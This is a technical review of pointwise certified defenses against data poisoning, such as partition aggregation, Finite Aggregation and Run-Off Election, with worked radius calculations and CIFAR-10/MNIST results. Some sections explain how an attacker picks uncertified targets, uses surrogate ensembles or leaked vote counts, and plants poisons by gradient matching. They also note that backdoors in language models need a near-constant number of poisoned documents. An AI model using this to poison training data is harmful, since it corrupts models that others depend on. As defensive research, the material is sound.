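# Targeted attacks on uncertified inputs and forced abstention under pointwise poisoning certificates

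## How a poisoning certificate covers a single prediction

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker inserts, deletes or alters examples in a machine-learning model's training set before the developer trains the model on it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first known case to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. It also lists real incidents, including several campaigns against Gmail's spam filter in which attackers sent millions of emails, hoping to get later malicious ones past the filter.

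An untargeted poisoning attack, which NIST calls availability poisoning, degrades the model on all inputs to make it useless, while a targeted attack changes the prediction on one or a few chosen inputs. For example, a spammer may only care about getting one particular email through a filter. Targeted attacks are also harder to notice. An untargeted attack usually shows up in the accuracy figures that developers monitor, but one flipped prediction in a test set of 10,000 changes accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. In a related form, backdoor poisoning, the attacker also adds a pattern (a "trigger") to the test input that the poisoned model has learned to associate with the attacker's label.

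Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) observe in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that most defenses withstand certain known attacks but often break when an attacker adapts. A certified defense comes with a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit. These proofs guarantee quite different things, however, and the difference is decisive for a targeted attack.

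The older kind of guarantee concerns average accuracy. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied a defender who removes outliers from the training data and then fits a support vector machine, a standard simple classifier. They proved that test error stays below about 7% when the task is to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and below about 10% when it is to tell dogs from fish. The proof assumes that training and test data have similar distributions, that removing outliers does not much change the clean data, and that the attacker cannot influence the outlier rule. When the defender computed the rule from the poisoned data, an attacker who added 30% poisoned data could raise the error on the digits to 40%.

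Even when all of this holds, an error bound of 7% allows seven wrong answers in every hundred and does not restrict which seven. Someone who wants one particular digit misread can therefore succeed without violating the bound. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) introduced the pointwise certificate to deal with this attacker in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*. Their classifier returns a number with each prediction, and changing up to that many training labels cannot change the prediction. They had in mind decisions such as loans and parole, where good average accuracy does not protect a particular person from a wrong decision.

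### From training data to votes

Rosenfeld and colleagues' certificates covered only changed labels. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) extended pointwise certificates to attackers who insert and delete whole examples. Its method, DPA, is a form of partition aggregation, in which the defender trains separate models on disjoint parts of the data and takes a vote over their predictions.

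1. A hash function turns each training example into an integer, and the remainder when the defender divides that integer by k decides which of k parts the example goes into. For images, Levine and Feizi simply add up the pixel values.
2. The defender trains k base models, one on each part.
3. Given a test input, each base model predicts a class, and the defender counts the votes for every class.
4. The ensemble returns the class with the most votes, which need not be a majority. If two classes have equal votes, it returns the one with the smaller class index.

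Two details in this recipe look like housekeeping, but the proof depends on them.

The hash must depend on the example alone. Suppose the defender instead assigned examples by their order in the dataset, the first to part 1, the second to part 2 and so on. An attacker who inserted one example at the start would shift every later example into a different part, and could change all k base models. With a hash, the other examples stay in the same parts. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, show that this is the essential condition on the data. The examples need not be independent draws from a distribution, as long as each one's part does not depend on anything else the attacker might have changed. This let them apply the same argument to graphs, where they hash each edge by the features of the nodes at its two ends.

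Training must also be deterministic. Neural networks normally start from random weights and go through their data in random order, so retraining on identical data can give a different model. Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each part and fix the random seed based on the part's number. An unchanged part then always produces the same base model and the same vote.

Partitioning leaves each base model with very little data. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so with k = 50 each base model trains on about 1,000 of them. In Levine and Feizi's experiments, these base models were right 56% of the time and the ensemble 70%. With k = 250, the figures fell to 35% and 56%. The method can fail outright when data is scarcer. Gosch and colleagues tried plain partitioning on Cora-ML, a graph dataset with seven classes, and found that 281 parts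 left each base model with four labelled nodes on average, fewer than the number of classes. They address this by having the models generate extra labels and edges for their own parts. They still describe partition-and-vote as the state of the art for images, and most of the evidence about these certificates comes from image classifiers.

### From votes to a certified radius

An attacker's poison budget is the number of training examples they may insert or delete. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the original and altered versions may hash to different parts.

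Suppose the attacker has a budget of r insertions or deletions. Each one changes the contents of exactly one part, so at most r parts change. The base models for the other parts stay the same and cast the same votes, so at most r votes change. In the worst case for the defender, a vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, so the winner loses one vote and the runner-up gains one. Each insertion or deletion therefore narrows the vote gap (the winner's votes minus the runner-up's on this test input) by at most 2.

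Write V(c) for the votes of the winning class c and V(c′) for those of a rival c′. After r poisons, c has at least V(c) − r votes and the rival has at most V(c′) + r. The winner keeps its place if

V(c) − r ≥ V(c′) + r + t(c′),

where t(c′) is 1 if the rival has a smaller class index than c, and 0 otherwise. The term is there because of the rule for ties: a rival with a smaller index only has to draw level, so the winner must stay a full vote ahead of it. Solving for r, and requiring the inequality to hold for every rival, gives the certified radius, the largest poison budget for which the theorem proves the prediction unchanged:

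radius = ⌊ ( V(c) − max over c′ ≠ c of [ V(c′) + t(c′) ] ) / 2 ⌋

To compute this value, we add one vote to the count of each rival with a smaller index than the winner, subtract the largest rival count from the winner's count, halve the difference, and round down to a whole number, as the half-brackets indicate.

With k = 50, an image might get 24 votes for class 3, 17 for class 5 and 9 for class 1, so the ensemble returns class 3. Class 5 has a larger index than 3, so it gets no extra vote and counts as 17. Class 1 has a smaller index, so it gets one extra vote and counts as 10. The largest rival count is 17, and half of 24 − 17 is 3.5, which rounds down to a radius of 3. The table shows an attacker who makes the most damaging change every time, turning a vote for class 3 into a vote for class 5.

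| Poisons | Class 3 | Class 5 | Class 1 | Returned label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 24 | 17 | 9 | 3 |
| 1 | 23 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 22 | 19 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 21 | 20 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 21 | 9 | 5 |

After three poisons, class 3 still leads by one vote, and a fourth can change the label. Any other route takes more poisons. Turning votes for class 1 into votes for class 5 would take eight, because each poison closes the gap between classes 3 and 5 by only one vote. An attacker who wants the output to be class 1 also needs at least eight, because class 1 starts 15 votes behind.

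The extra vote makes no difference here, since the gap to class 5 is odd. It matters when the gap is even. With 24 votes against 18, three poisons produce a tie at 21. If the runner-up is class 5, class 3 wins the tie and the radius is 3; if the runner-up is class 1, class 3 loses it and the radius is 2. (Other tie rules shift the count again.)

The formula also caps the radius at k/2, or 25 for an ensemble of 50, even if all the base models agree. Real votes are far from unanimous. On CIFAR-10 with 50 base models, Levine and Feizi could certify half of the test images against nine insertions or deletions.

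The certificate holds even if the poisoner knows the learning algorithm perfectly, as Rosenfeld and colleagues assume. In DPA, such a poisoner could even steer poisons into chosen parts. Under the pixel-sum hash, making one pixel one step brighter moves an image to the next part. The derivation already allows for this because it assumes that every poison lands where it does the most harm.

The defender can compute the certificate without knowing whether the training data is clean. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) states the theorem for any pair of training sets, so the defender can count votes on the data as it stands. A radius of 3 then means that every training set within three insertions or deletions of this one leads to the same label. If the attacker made at most three such changes, training on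 the clean set would also give that label.

Papers count the poisoning budget differently. Jia and colleagues count a modified example as one change, while DPA counts it as two. Levine and Feizi have a separate version for attackers who can only alter labels. In that version a flipped label affects one part and counts once, so its much larger radii are not comparable with those for insertions and deletions. Experiments on language models give some support for stating the budget as a number of examples rather than a percentage of the training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that planting a backdoor took roughly the same number of poisoned documents however large the training set was. These models were undefended, and the finding does not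 extend the certificates to language models.

Some pointwise certificates use random ensembles instead of a fixed partition. In bagging, which Jia and colleagues certify, each base model trains on a random subsample of the data. In label smoothing, each trains after the defender has randomly flipped some labels. The defender can train only a limited number of models (1,000 in Jia and colleagues' default setting), so the vote shares are estimates and the certificates carry an error probability, by default a 0.1% chance that at least one radius in the test set is wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this error for linear classifiers by bounding the vote share analytically instead of sampling.

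### Where the guarantee stops

A certificate guarantees that the label would have been the same without the poison, but not that the label is correct. If the image in the example belongs to class 5, the radius is still 3, and the certificate protects a wrong prediction. Rosenfeld (2020) writes of such a prediction in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* that "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways." The guarantee also makes the mistake harder to correct, since adding three correctly labeled training images cannot change the prediction either.

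A poisoning certificate applies only to the exact input it was computed for. A certificate for a photograph does not cover the same photograph with a trigger pasted into the corner, because the base models may vote differently on the altered image. The theorem also assumes that the hash function and training procedure are fixed, so it offers no protection against someone who can edit the training code or tamper with the finished models. Nor does it cover poisoning of outside components, so when Jia and colleagues built base models on top of a pretrained network, they had to assume that nobody had poisoned that network.

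For budgets above the radius, the certificate doesn't establish whether an attack can change the prediction. In the example, four inserted or deleted examples can change the label only if they fall in four different parts and each turns a base model from class 3 to class 5. The proof assumes the attacker can do this because it treats the base models as black boxes, but a real attacker may not be able to. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) obtains tighter certificates against label flips by using information from inside the base models, so the radius from vote counts alone is best read as a lower bound.

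The opposite error, trusting a large radius when the attacker's budget is larger, is more dangerous. In the example, ten poisons could leave class 5, the attacker's label, ahead by 27 votes to 14. A defender who counted votes on that training set would find a radius of 6 around class 5. The certificate would be valid, because the clean training set is ten changes away, outside the region the certificate covers. An input with a vote gap of 0 or 1 has a radius of 0, so the theorem does not rule out even an attack that inserts a single example.

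## Which inputs stay uncertified, and how many there are

Few correctly labelled inputs have a radius of 0. When Wang and colleagues ran partition aggregation on CIFAR-10 with 50 base models, the ensemble labelled 70.15% of the test images correctly, and 67.85% of all test images were correct and had a radius of at least 1. That leaves 2.30% that were correct with a radius of 0. The share of images that are correct but uncertified grows quickly as the poisoning budget rises.

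The 67.85% is a certified fraction, the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as a stated budget. Many papers call it certified accuracy. All other inputs form the uncertified remainder, which includes inputs that the ensemble gets wrong without any attack and inputs that it gets right by too small a margin. Subtracting the certified fraction from the accuracy without an attack gives the share of inputs in the second group. The table shows this breakdown for plain partition aggregation, calculated from Wang and colleagues' results, as percentages of all test inputs. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits.

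| Dataset | Budget | Certified | Correct but uncertified | Wrong without attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, k = 50 | 1 | 67.85 | 2.30 | 29.85 |
| CIFAR-10, k = 50 | 5 | 58.07 | 12.08 | 29.85 |
| CIFAR-10, k = 50 | 10 | 46.44 | 23.71 | 29.85 |
| CIFAR-10, k = 50 | 20 | 19.36 | 50.79 | 29.85 |
| MNIST, k = 1200 | 50 | 94.12 | 1.63 | 4.25 |
| MNIST, k = 1200 | 200 | 86.45 | 9.30 | 4.25 |
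| MNIST, k = 1200 | 400 | 61.78 | 33.97 | 4.25 |

The ensemble already misclassifies the inputs in the last column, so an attacker who only wants a mistake on one of them doesn't need any poison, although forcing a particular wrong label may still take some. Wang and colleagues assign these inputs a radius of −1, so they never count as certified, even if the base models agree overwhelmingly on the wrong class.

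The correct but uncertified inputs are the ones where poisoning might turn a right answer into a wrong one. On CIFAR-10, they make up about a third of the correctly classified images at a budget of 10 images, and nearly three quarters at a budget of 20, which is 0.04% of the training set.

In absolute terms, MNIST is much safer. The ensemble still certifies most digits against 400 insertions or deletions, 0.67% of its training set. But a budget of 50 is a light test for 1,200 base models because it is only a twelfth of their largest possible radius, whereas a budget of 10 is 40% of the largest possible radius for 50 base models. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) extends the MNIST results to a budget of 500, where plain partition aggregation certifies only 32.42% of the digits. About 63% are then correct but uncertified, a larger share than on CIFAR-10 at a budget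 of 20. The small share of correct but uncertified digits at a budget of 50 therefore partly reflects the choice of budget.

### Why the vote gaps are narrow

If only two classes receive votes, 50 base models must split at least 35 to 15 to certify a budget of 10 and 45 to 5 to certify 20. The base models are 56% accurate, so an image gets only about 28 correct votes on average, and the images with large radii are therefore the easy ones that nearly every base model gets right.

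The obvious remedy is to use more base models, since an attacker would then have more votes to change. However, the base models also get worse, because each has less data. Levine and Feizi's full results on CIFAR-10 show both effects. (Their accuracies differ from Wang and colleagues' by less than a quarter of a percentage point.)

| k | Images per base model | Largest possible radius | Base accuracy | Ensemble accuracy | Median radius |
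| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1,000 | 25 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 125 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| 1000 | 50 | 500 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

The median radius is the largest budget at which the ensemble still certifies half of the test images. With 1,000 base models, no such budget exists because the ensemble classifies fewer than half of the images correctly. Each base model sees about five images per class and is right 23% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The ensemble is more accurate than its members because their correct votes all go to one class while their wrong votes are spread over nine, but the correct class's resulting lead is narrow relative to the number of voters.

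The best k depends on the budget the defender cares about. Going from 50 to 250 base models lowers the certified fraction from 46.44% to 44.31% at a budget of 10, but raises it from 19.36% to 34.01% at a budget of 20. At a budget of 50, the larger ensemble certifies 13.55% of the images, while the smaller one can't certify any.

The make-up of the remainder changes too. At a budget of 20, the share of images that are correct but uncertified falls from 50.79% to 21.83%, while the share misclassified without any attack rises from 29.85% to 44.16%. The increase in these errors accounts for about half of the apparent progress against the attacker.

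The accuracy lost by adding base models depends on the task. On MNIST, going from 1,200 to 3,000 base models leaves each one with 20 training digits, about two per class. Base accuracy drops from 77% to 50%, but the ensemble loses only 2.5 points and the median radius rises from 448 to 509. On GTSRB, which has 43 classes of German traffic sign photographs, going from 50 to 100 base models cuts ensemble accuracy from 89% to 56% and the median radius from 20 to 4. With 100 base models, each has about nine photographs per class on average, which is apparently too few.

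A large ensemble may also require the defender to train and store thousands of models, evaluate all of them for each prediction, and collect potentially thousands of times more data than a single classifier needs, according to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024). Certificates favor large k partly because they count only votes. For label flips, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* analyzed the internals of the base models and certified 26.5% more flips in the median with 10 parts than with 1,000.

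### Two ways to enlarge the radii

The voting certificate assumes that every poison moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up. Wang and colleagues' method, Finite Aggregation, instead calculates how much each poison could actually change the vote.

The defender hashes the training data into kd small parts instead of k, then trains kd base models, each on a fixed selection of d parts. With k = 50 and d = 16, there are 800 parts and 800 base models. Each base model still trains on about 1,000 images, and each image is now in the training sets of 16 base models, which is again one fiftieth of the ensemble.

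Suppose 16 base models use a certain part, and 10 of them vote for the winner, 4 for the runner-up and 2 for other classes. At worst, poisoning that part could make all 16 vote for the runner-up. The 10 models that leave the winner would close the gap by 20 votes, the 2 others would close it by 2, and the 4 that already vote for the runner-up would not change it. The total is 22, compared with 32 under the assumption behind plain partition aggregation. The defender computes this number for every part, adds up the r largest, and certifies a budget of r if the gap is larger than the sum, or equal to it when the tie rule favours the winner. This condition must hold for every rival class.

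On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, this raised the certified fraction at a budget of 10 from 46.44% to 50.31%, without lowering clean accuracy. At a budget of 20, the gain was 0.57 points. This is expected, because an image that can survive 20 poisons has nearly unanimous votes. The worst parts therefore contain hardly any base models that already vote for the runner-up, and the new count is almost the same as the old one. To isolate the effect, Wang and colleagues also applied both certificates to the same base models. The radius grew for 38% of the images, by 1.18 on average. The method needs d times as many base models, in this case 1,600.

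Rezaei and colleagues' Run-Off Election changes the vote instead. Plain voting ignores the base models that chose neither of the two leading classes, although these models also score every class. The first round of a run-off picks the two classes with the most votes. In the second round, every base model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

Take the earlier example of 24 votes for class 3, 17 for class 5 and 9 for class 1, which has a radius of 3. The nine models that voted for class 1 now have to choose between classes 3 and 5. If seven of them prefer class 3, the second round ends 31 to 19, and an attacker needs seven poisons to reverse it. But the attacker now has other routes as well, and the certificate has to cover all of them:

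- They could eliminate class 3 in the first round by lifting two other classes above it. Here that takes eight poisons, enough to bring class 1 level with class 5 at 17 while class 3 falls to 16.
- They could help a third class overtake class 5 in the first round and then beat class 3 in the second. This can mean taking votes away from the runner-up, which would be pointless under plain voting. For class 1 it also takes eight poisons, if the models that voted for class 5 split 9 to 8 in favour of class 3 over class 1.

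The shortest route takes seven, so the radius is 6 instead of 3. If seven of the nine had preferred class 5, the second round would have ended 26 to 24 and the radius would have fallen to 1.

On average, the run-off certifies more inputs. With the same 50 base models on CIFAR-10, it raised the certified fraction from 46.44% to 49.09% at a budget of 10, and from 19.36% to 21.30% at a budget of 20. With 250 base models, it raised the fraction from 18.99% to 23.16% at a budget of 40. These gains need no extra training, and they are well above the variation of about 0.2 points that Rezaei and colleagues found when they repeated the 50-model experiment 16 times. At small budgets, the run-off sometimes certifies slightly fewer inputs because it brings in base models that are unreliable on the given image.

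The paper also reports a much larger improvement of 27 points, most of which comes from stronger base models. For each part of the data, Rezaei and colleagues trained 32 networks from different random seeds and averaged their scores to make one base model. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and a budget of 20, these boosted ensembles certified 46.95% of the images under plain voting and 47.61% with the run-off. Finite Aggregation, the method against which the 27-point improvement is measured, certified 19.93%.

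Even the boosting result looks odd. The certified fraction was 25.97% with 16 networks per part, so doubling the number of networks added 21 points. In every other setting where this was tested, doubling changed the certified fraction by less than one point. It would be good for someone else to reproduce the result before anyone relies on it.

All these figures date from 2021 to 2023 and come from a small image network. They are not obviously obsolete, because in April 2026 *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* still cited the same methods as the state of the art against general poisoning.

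Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, give a newer certificate against insertions and deletions that computes how many poisons an attacker needs to produce one specified output. Their algorithm moves votes to the attacker's chosen class from whichever classes are ahead, until the chosen class wins. Under plain voting, an attacker with five poisons might change the label in the example above, but could not make it class 1. An input can therefore be uncertified against change in general and still be certified against the label the attacker wants. This matters more for language models, which have tens of thousands of possible next tokens, most of them harmless. For protection against any change to a single token, Ghitu and Wicker use the standard voting certificate.

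Outside voting ensembles, *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims to certify ordinary, unmodified training.

### How much room a better defense has

Each of these methods leaves many CIFAR-10 inputs uncertified. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) suggest that the amount of poisoning any certificate can tolerate is limited, and that the limit differs from input to input.

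Take an input x whose most likely label is y. Let n be the smallest number of clean training examples from which some learning algorithm predicts y with at least a fixed probability. The conjecture states that, for any learning algorithm trained on N examples, an attacker who knows the clean data distribution can reduce the probability of predicting y to chance level or below by inserting and deleting on the order of N/n examples on average. This estimate holds only up to a constant factor, so the conjecture does not give an actual number of images for CIFAR-10.

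Intuitively, if one in every n examples is poisoned, then a random sample of n examples, just enough to learn the right answer for x, will contain about one poisoned example.

Wang and colleagues proved the relationship in three artificial settings:

- **Matching clusters to labels.** The inputs already fall into perfect groups, one per class, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which group. With c classes this takes on the order of c examples, and an attacker needs to change on the order of N/c.
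- **Pure memorization.** There are m possible inputs with unrelated labels, so an example of one input says nothing about another. The learner has to see x itself, which takes on the order of m examples. The training set contains x about N/m times, and an attacker who changes those copies wins.
- **Round Gaussian clouds.** Each class is a cloud of points of the same shape around an unknown centre. The closer x is to being equally far from its own centre and the next nearest one, the more examples the learner needs and the fewer poisons the attacker needs.

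The proofs also exclude learning algorithms that ignore the training data, such as one that always answers "cat", because these can't be poisoned. The proof for the Gaussian case constructs a second, legitimate data distribution close to the real one, in which x has a different correct label. Any learner must fail on one of the two. If it fails on the real distribution, the attacker needn't do anything, and if it fails on the second, the attacker can change a small share of the real data so that it looks like data from the second. The claim remains a conjecture for photographs and neural networks.

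If it is true, partition aggregation is already close to the best possible method in one specific sense. Suppose each part contains n examples, and a base model trained on n examples votes for the winning class with probability p₁ and for the runner-up with probability p₂. Ignoring ties and rounding, the certified radius is about

(p₁ − p₂) · N / (2n).

With N = 50,000, n = 1,000 and a vote of 35 to 15, this gives a radius of 0.4 × 50,000 / 2,000 = 10. The radius grows in proportion to N/n, like the conjectured ceiling. Changing the voting scheme could improve only the constant, and any larger improvement would have to come from base models that learn from fewer examples.

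A constant factor matters here, however. On CIFAR-10 with 50 base models, doubling the budget from 10 to 20 reduces the share of images certified from 46% to 19%.

To test the practical advice, Wang and colleagues trained the base models with stronger data augmentation, which shows each model many altered versions of its few images. On CIFAR-10, the base models then needed about half as much data for the same accuracy, so the ensemble could include about twice as many of them. At a similar certified fraction, the budget that the ensemble tolerated roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs.

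They also looked at an apparent counterexample, a nearest-neighbour defence that tolerated many more poisons than partition aggregation when the defender could accept low accuracy. That defence compared images using hand-designed features. Partition aggregation did about as well when they gave it base models built on the same features.

These experiments are good evidence that data-efficient base models make stronger defenses. They are weaker evidence about the ceiling, because they only show that one defense improves, and the conjecture is about a limit on all defenses.

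### Rare classes and atypical inputs

The conjecture applies to each input separately, so it predicts that some kinds of input will stay uncertified more often than others. For instance, Wang and colleagues don't expect all handwritten digits to be equally vulnerable, because a 1 is easy to learn, while 6, 8 and 9 look more alike and take more examples to learn.

The same reasoning extends to rare classes. Suppose a learner needs 50 examples of a class to recognise its members. If the class makes up 10% of the data, the learner needs a sample of about 500, and if it makes up 1%, about 5,000. The conjectured number of poisons is then ten times smaller for the rare class. An atypical member of a common class could be similarly vulnerable if only a handful of training examples help the learner classify it. The extreme case resembles the memorization setting, in which the attacker needs to change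 only the copies of x. Both extensions are inferences from the conjecture, and nobody has proved them for real image data.

Partition aggregation also limits the certified radius for rare classes, and this limit doesn't depend on the conjecture. A base model normally can't vote for a label that is missing from its training data. If a class has 20 training examples and the ensemble has 50 base models, at most 20 of them can vote for it. The other 30 votes go to other classes, and in a ten-class task at least one rival must get at least four of them. The gap is then at most 16 and the radius at most 8, even if a base model could learn the class perfectly from a single example. In the same ensemble, a common class could have a radius of 25.

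Measurements of this unevenness are hard to find. Levine and Feizi, Wang and colleagues, and Rezaei and colleagues all report their main results as averages over whole test sets, so a class could have almost no certified members even when the overall certified fraction is 46%. A defender could easily check this by grouping the radii by class, since they are already computed for each input.

The closest evidence comes from attacks, and it suggests that class averages would also hide large differences between images. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) tested attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes, trying to get each image misclassified as each of the nine other classes, with eight trials per combination and a poisoning budget of 1%. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the 900 combinations of image and wrong label succeeded in every trial,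 while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials. Images from one class can therefore differ widely in how easily an attacker can change their predicted labels. We can't infer from these results which planes would have small radii, because 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, twenty times the largest radius that 50 base models can certify.

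## How an attacker can choose the target

How much an attacker gains from the uncertified remainder depends on how many different inputs would serve their purpose.

Some attackers have a fixed target. Someone who wants a bank's model to approve a particular loan application has to accept whatever certified radius that application has. Other attackers can target any input in a set. A spammer with twenty versions of an email needs only one of them to pass the filter. The least constrained attackers can target any input, for example to discredit a system by publishing a single mistake.

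The certified fraction gives the odds for a fixed target, provided the target resembles a randomly drawn test input. If 95% of inputs are certified, there is a 5% chance that this one isn't. The odds are better for an attacker with a set of acceptable inputs. Write q for the certified fraction and s for the number of inputs that would serve. If certification were independent across inputs, all s of them would be certified with probability qˢ, so the chance that at least one is uncertified would be

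1 − qˢ.

With q = 0.95 and s = 20, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

| Certified fraction | 1 acceptable input | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

If any of 20 inputs would suit the attacker, the defender needs a certified fraction q of about 99.7% to keep the attacker's chance of finding an uncertified one at 5%. CIFAR-10 ensembles certify far less. With 50 base models and a budget of 10, q is 0.46, and an attacker who would accept any of five images has a 98% chance of finding an uncertified one. The chance of a successful attack may be lower, because the ensemble gets some uncertified inputs wrong anyway, and its predictions on others may be hard to change in practice.

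An attacker who is willing to target any input needs only one that is uncertified. If a test set has 10,000 images and 95% are certified, the attacker can choose from the other 500 and pick the one whose prediction looks easiest to change. The defender can learn almost nothing about this attacker from the average radius, because the smallest radius is the one that matters.

### When uncertified inputs cluster

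The formula assumes independence, which is unlikely to hold. Twenty rewordings of the same email are similar inputs for the base models, so probably either all of them are certified or none are. In the extreme case, the chance stays at 5% however many rewordings the spammer writes.

Clustering of uncertified inputs can also help the attacker. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, 95% of all inputs are certified, and the uncertified ones all belong to one class. Half of that class is then uncertified. An attacker who would accept any of 20 random images from it is almost certain to find an uncertified one (the chance of failure is about one in a million), while an attacker who needs an image from another class will find none. Averaged over the ten classes, the chance of success is 10%, compared with 64% if the uncertified inputs were spread evenly. Clustering therefore lowers the average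 chance for attackers whose goal is fixed in advance, but raises it for an attacker who can choose the class with the uncertified inputs.

A defender who has computed the radii can list the sets of inputs that an attacker might plausibly accept as targets and check whether every input in each set is certified, without using the formula.

### What the attacker needs to know

An attacker needs the training data, the hash function that partitions it, and the training procedure, including the random seeds, to compute a certified radius exactly. Partition aggregation is deterministic, so an attacker who has all of these can rebuild every base model and get the same vote counts as the defender. If the deployed system shows vote counts along with its answers, the attacker can read the gap between the two highest counts directly.

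Many attackers will know less and will have to rely on a surrogate, a model of their own that they hope behaves like the victim's. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) tested this approach with an attacker who can add training examples but can't see the victim's data or the finished model. For CIFAR-10, the victim trained on half of the training images, and the attacker used the other half to find groups of similar images worth attacking. The five worst-hit groups lost an average of 62 percentage points of accuracy when the surrogate used to find them had the same architecture as the victim's network, and 16 points when it had a different one. A surrogate with a different architecture was still useful, but most of the damage depended on knowing the victim's architecture.

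An attacker targeting a voting ensemble could partition similar data, train their own base models on the partitions and see which inputs get close votes. This surrogate ensemble's vote counts would differ from the real ones, but the attacker only needs to know roughly which inputs have close votes. How well this works is an open question, since Jagielski and colleagues attacked single networks.

A defender might therefore want to keep the vote gaps, the hash function or the seeds secret. This could make good targets harder to find, but it doesn't enlarge any certificate, because the proof allows for an attacker who knows everything. An attacker who picks a target at random still gets an uncertified input with probability 1 − q.

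A defender can get a different kind of guarantee by drawing secret randomness after the attacker has finished. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, analyse a learner that trains on a small random subsample of the data. If the attacker can replace b of the m training examples, the subsample has √(m/b) examples, and the probability that it contains any poison is at most √(b/m). With 50,000 examples and five replacements, the subsample has 100 examples and at most a 1% chance of containing a poisoned one.

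This holds for any target, but 100 images are far too few to learn CIFAR-10 well, and the result gives no certified radius for individual predictions. It also requires the learner's choice of images to stay secret, because an attacker who knew which 100 the learner would use could put all five poisons among them.

### Predicting which targets are easy

According to the Lethal Dose Conjecture, the easiest inputs to target are those that take the most clean examples to learn. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that this number is usually unknown and hard to determine in practice. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (William Xu and colleagues, revised September 2026) proposes four measures that anyone with a clean model can compute without running an attack.

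The paper starts from the uneven results on CIFAR-10 planes described above, where the attack succeeded in every trial for some combinations of image and wrong label and usually failed for others. The attack was gradient matching, which makes barely visible changes to training images and leaves their labels correct. It chooses the changes so that training on these images pushes the model in roughly the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label. The attacker altered 1% of the training set and knew the clean data, the architecture and the training scheme. Xu and colleagues gave the attacker this much knowledge because success had dropped severely in earlier benchmarks when attackers had to use surrogates.

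Two of the measures track how a model classifies the target during ordinary training. Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) was calculated from 100 clean CIFAR-10 models, each trained from different random starting weights for 40 passes over the data. Each model classified the target after every pass, and EPA is the share of these 4,000 predictions that were correct. The dominant prediction score (DPS) is the share that went to the most common label, so it doesn't require knowing the true label. High scores are supposed to indicate hard targets.

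The other two measures also take into account which wrong label the attacker wants. The poisoning distance asks how far the weights of a clean model have to move before it gives that label:

δ = min { η > 0 : f(x; w − ηg) = y′ }

Here f(x; w) is the label that a model with weights w gives to the target x, y′ is the attacker's label, and g is the gradient of the loss for that label. Subtracting a multiple of g from the weights makes the model more likely to predict y′, and δ is the smallest multiple that changes the prediction to y′ in a single step. The fourth measure, τ, is a lower bound on the share of poisoned data needed to make training converge to those shifted weights. τ isn't a certificate for the target, because an attack could lead to other weights that also misclassify it.

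To test EPA, Xu and colleagues took the 50 images with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest in each of the ten classes. They attacked each image eight times for each of the nine wrong labels, for 72,000 runs in total. They also tried two other attacks, feature collision and bullseye polytope, on models built on a pretrained network, and repeated the comparison on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

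| Setting | Attack | High EPA (predicted hard) | Low EPA (predicted easy) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 planes, trained from scratch | Gradient matching | 47.3% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained network | Feature collision | 1.2% | 28.4% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained network | Bullseye polytope | 49.8% | 94.7% |
| TinyImageNet, wrong label 1 | Gradient matching | 65.6% | 25.0% |
| TinyImageNet, wrong label 2 | Gradient matching | 78.1% | 53.1% |
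| TinyImageNet, wrong label 1 | Bullseye polytope | 71.9% | 34.4% |
| TinyImageNet, wrong label 2 | Bullseye polytope | 59.4% | 75.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the difference is large, although the first row may exaggerate it. Clean models usually misclassify some of the images with very low EPA, such as a car with a score of 0.03. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong label, the clean model already gave the attacker's label. Xu and colleagues report removing these when they test δ and τ, but not when they test EPA. The results with a pretrained network are more convincing because those tests used only images that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training.

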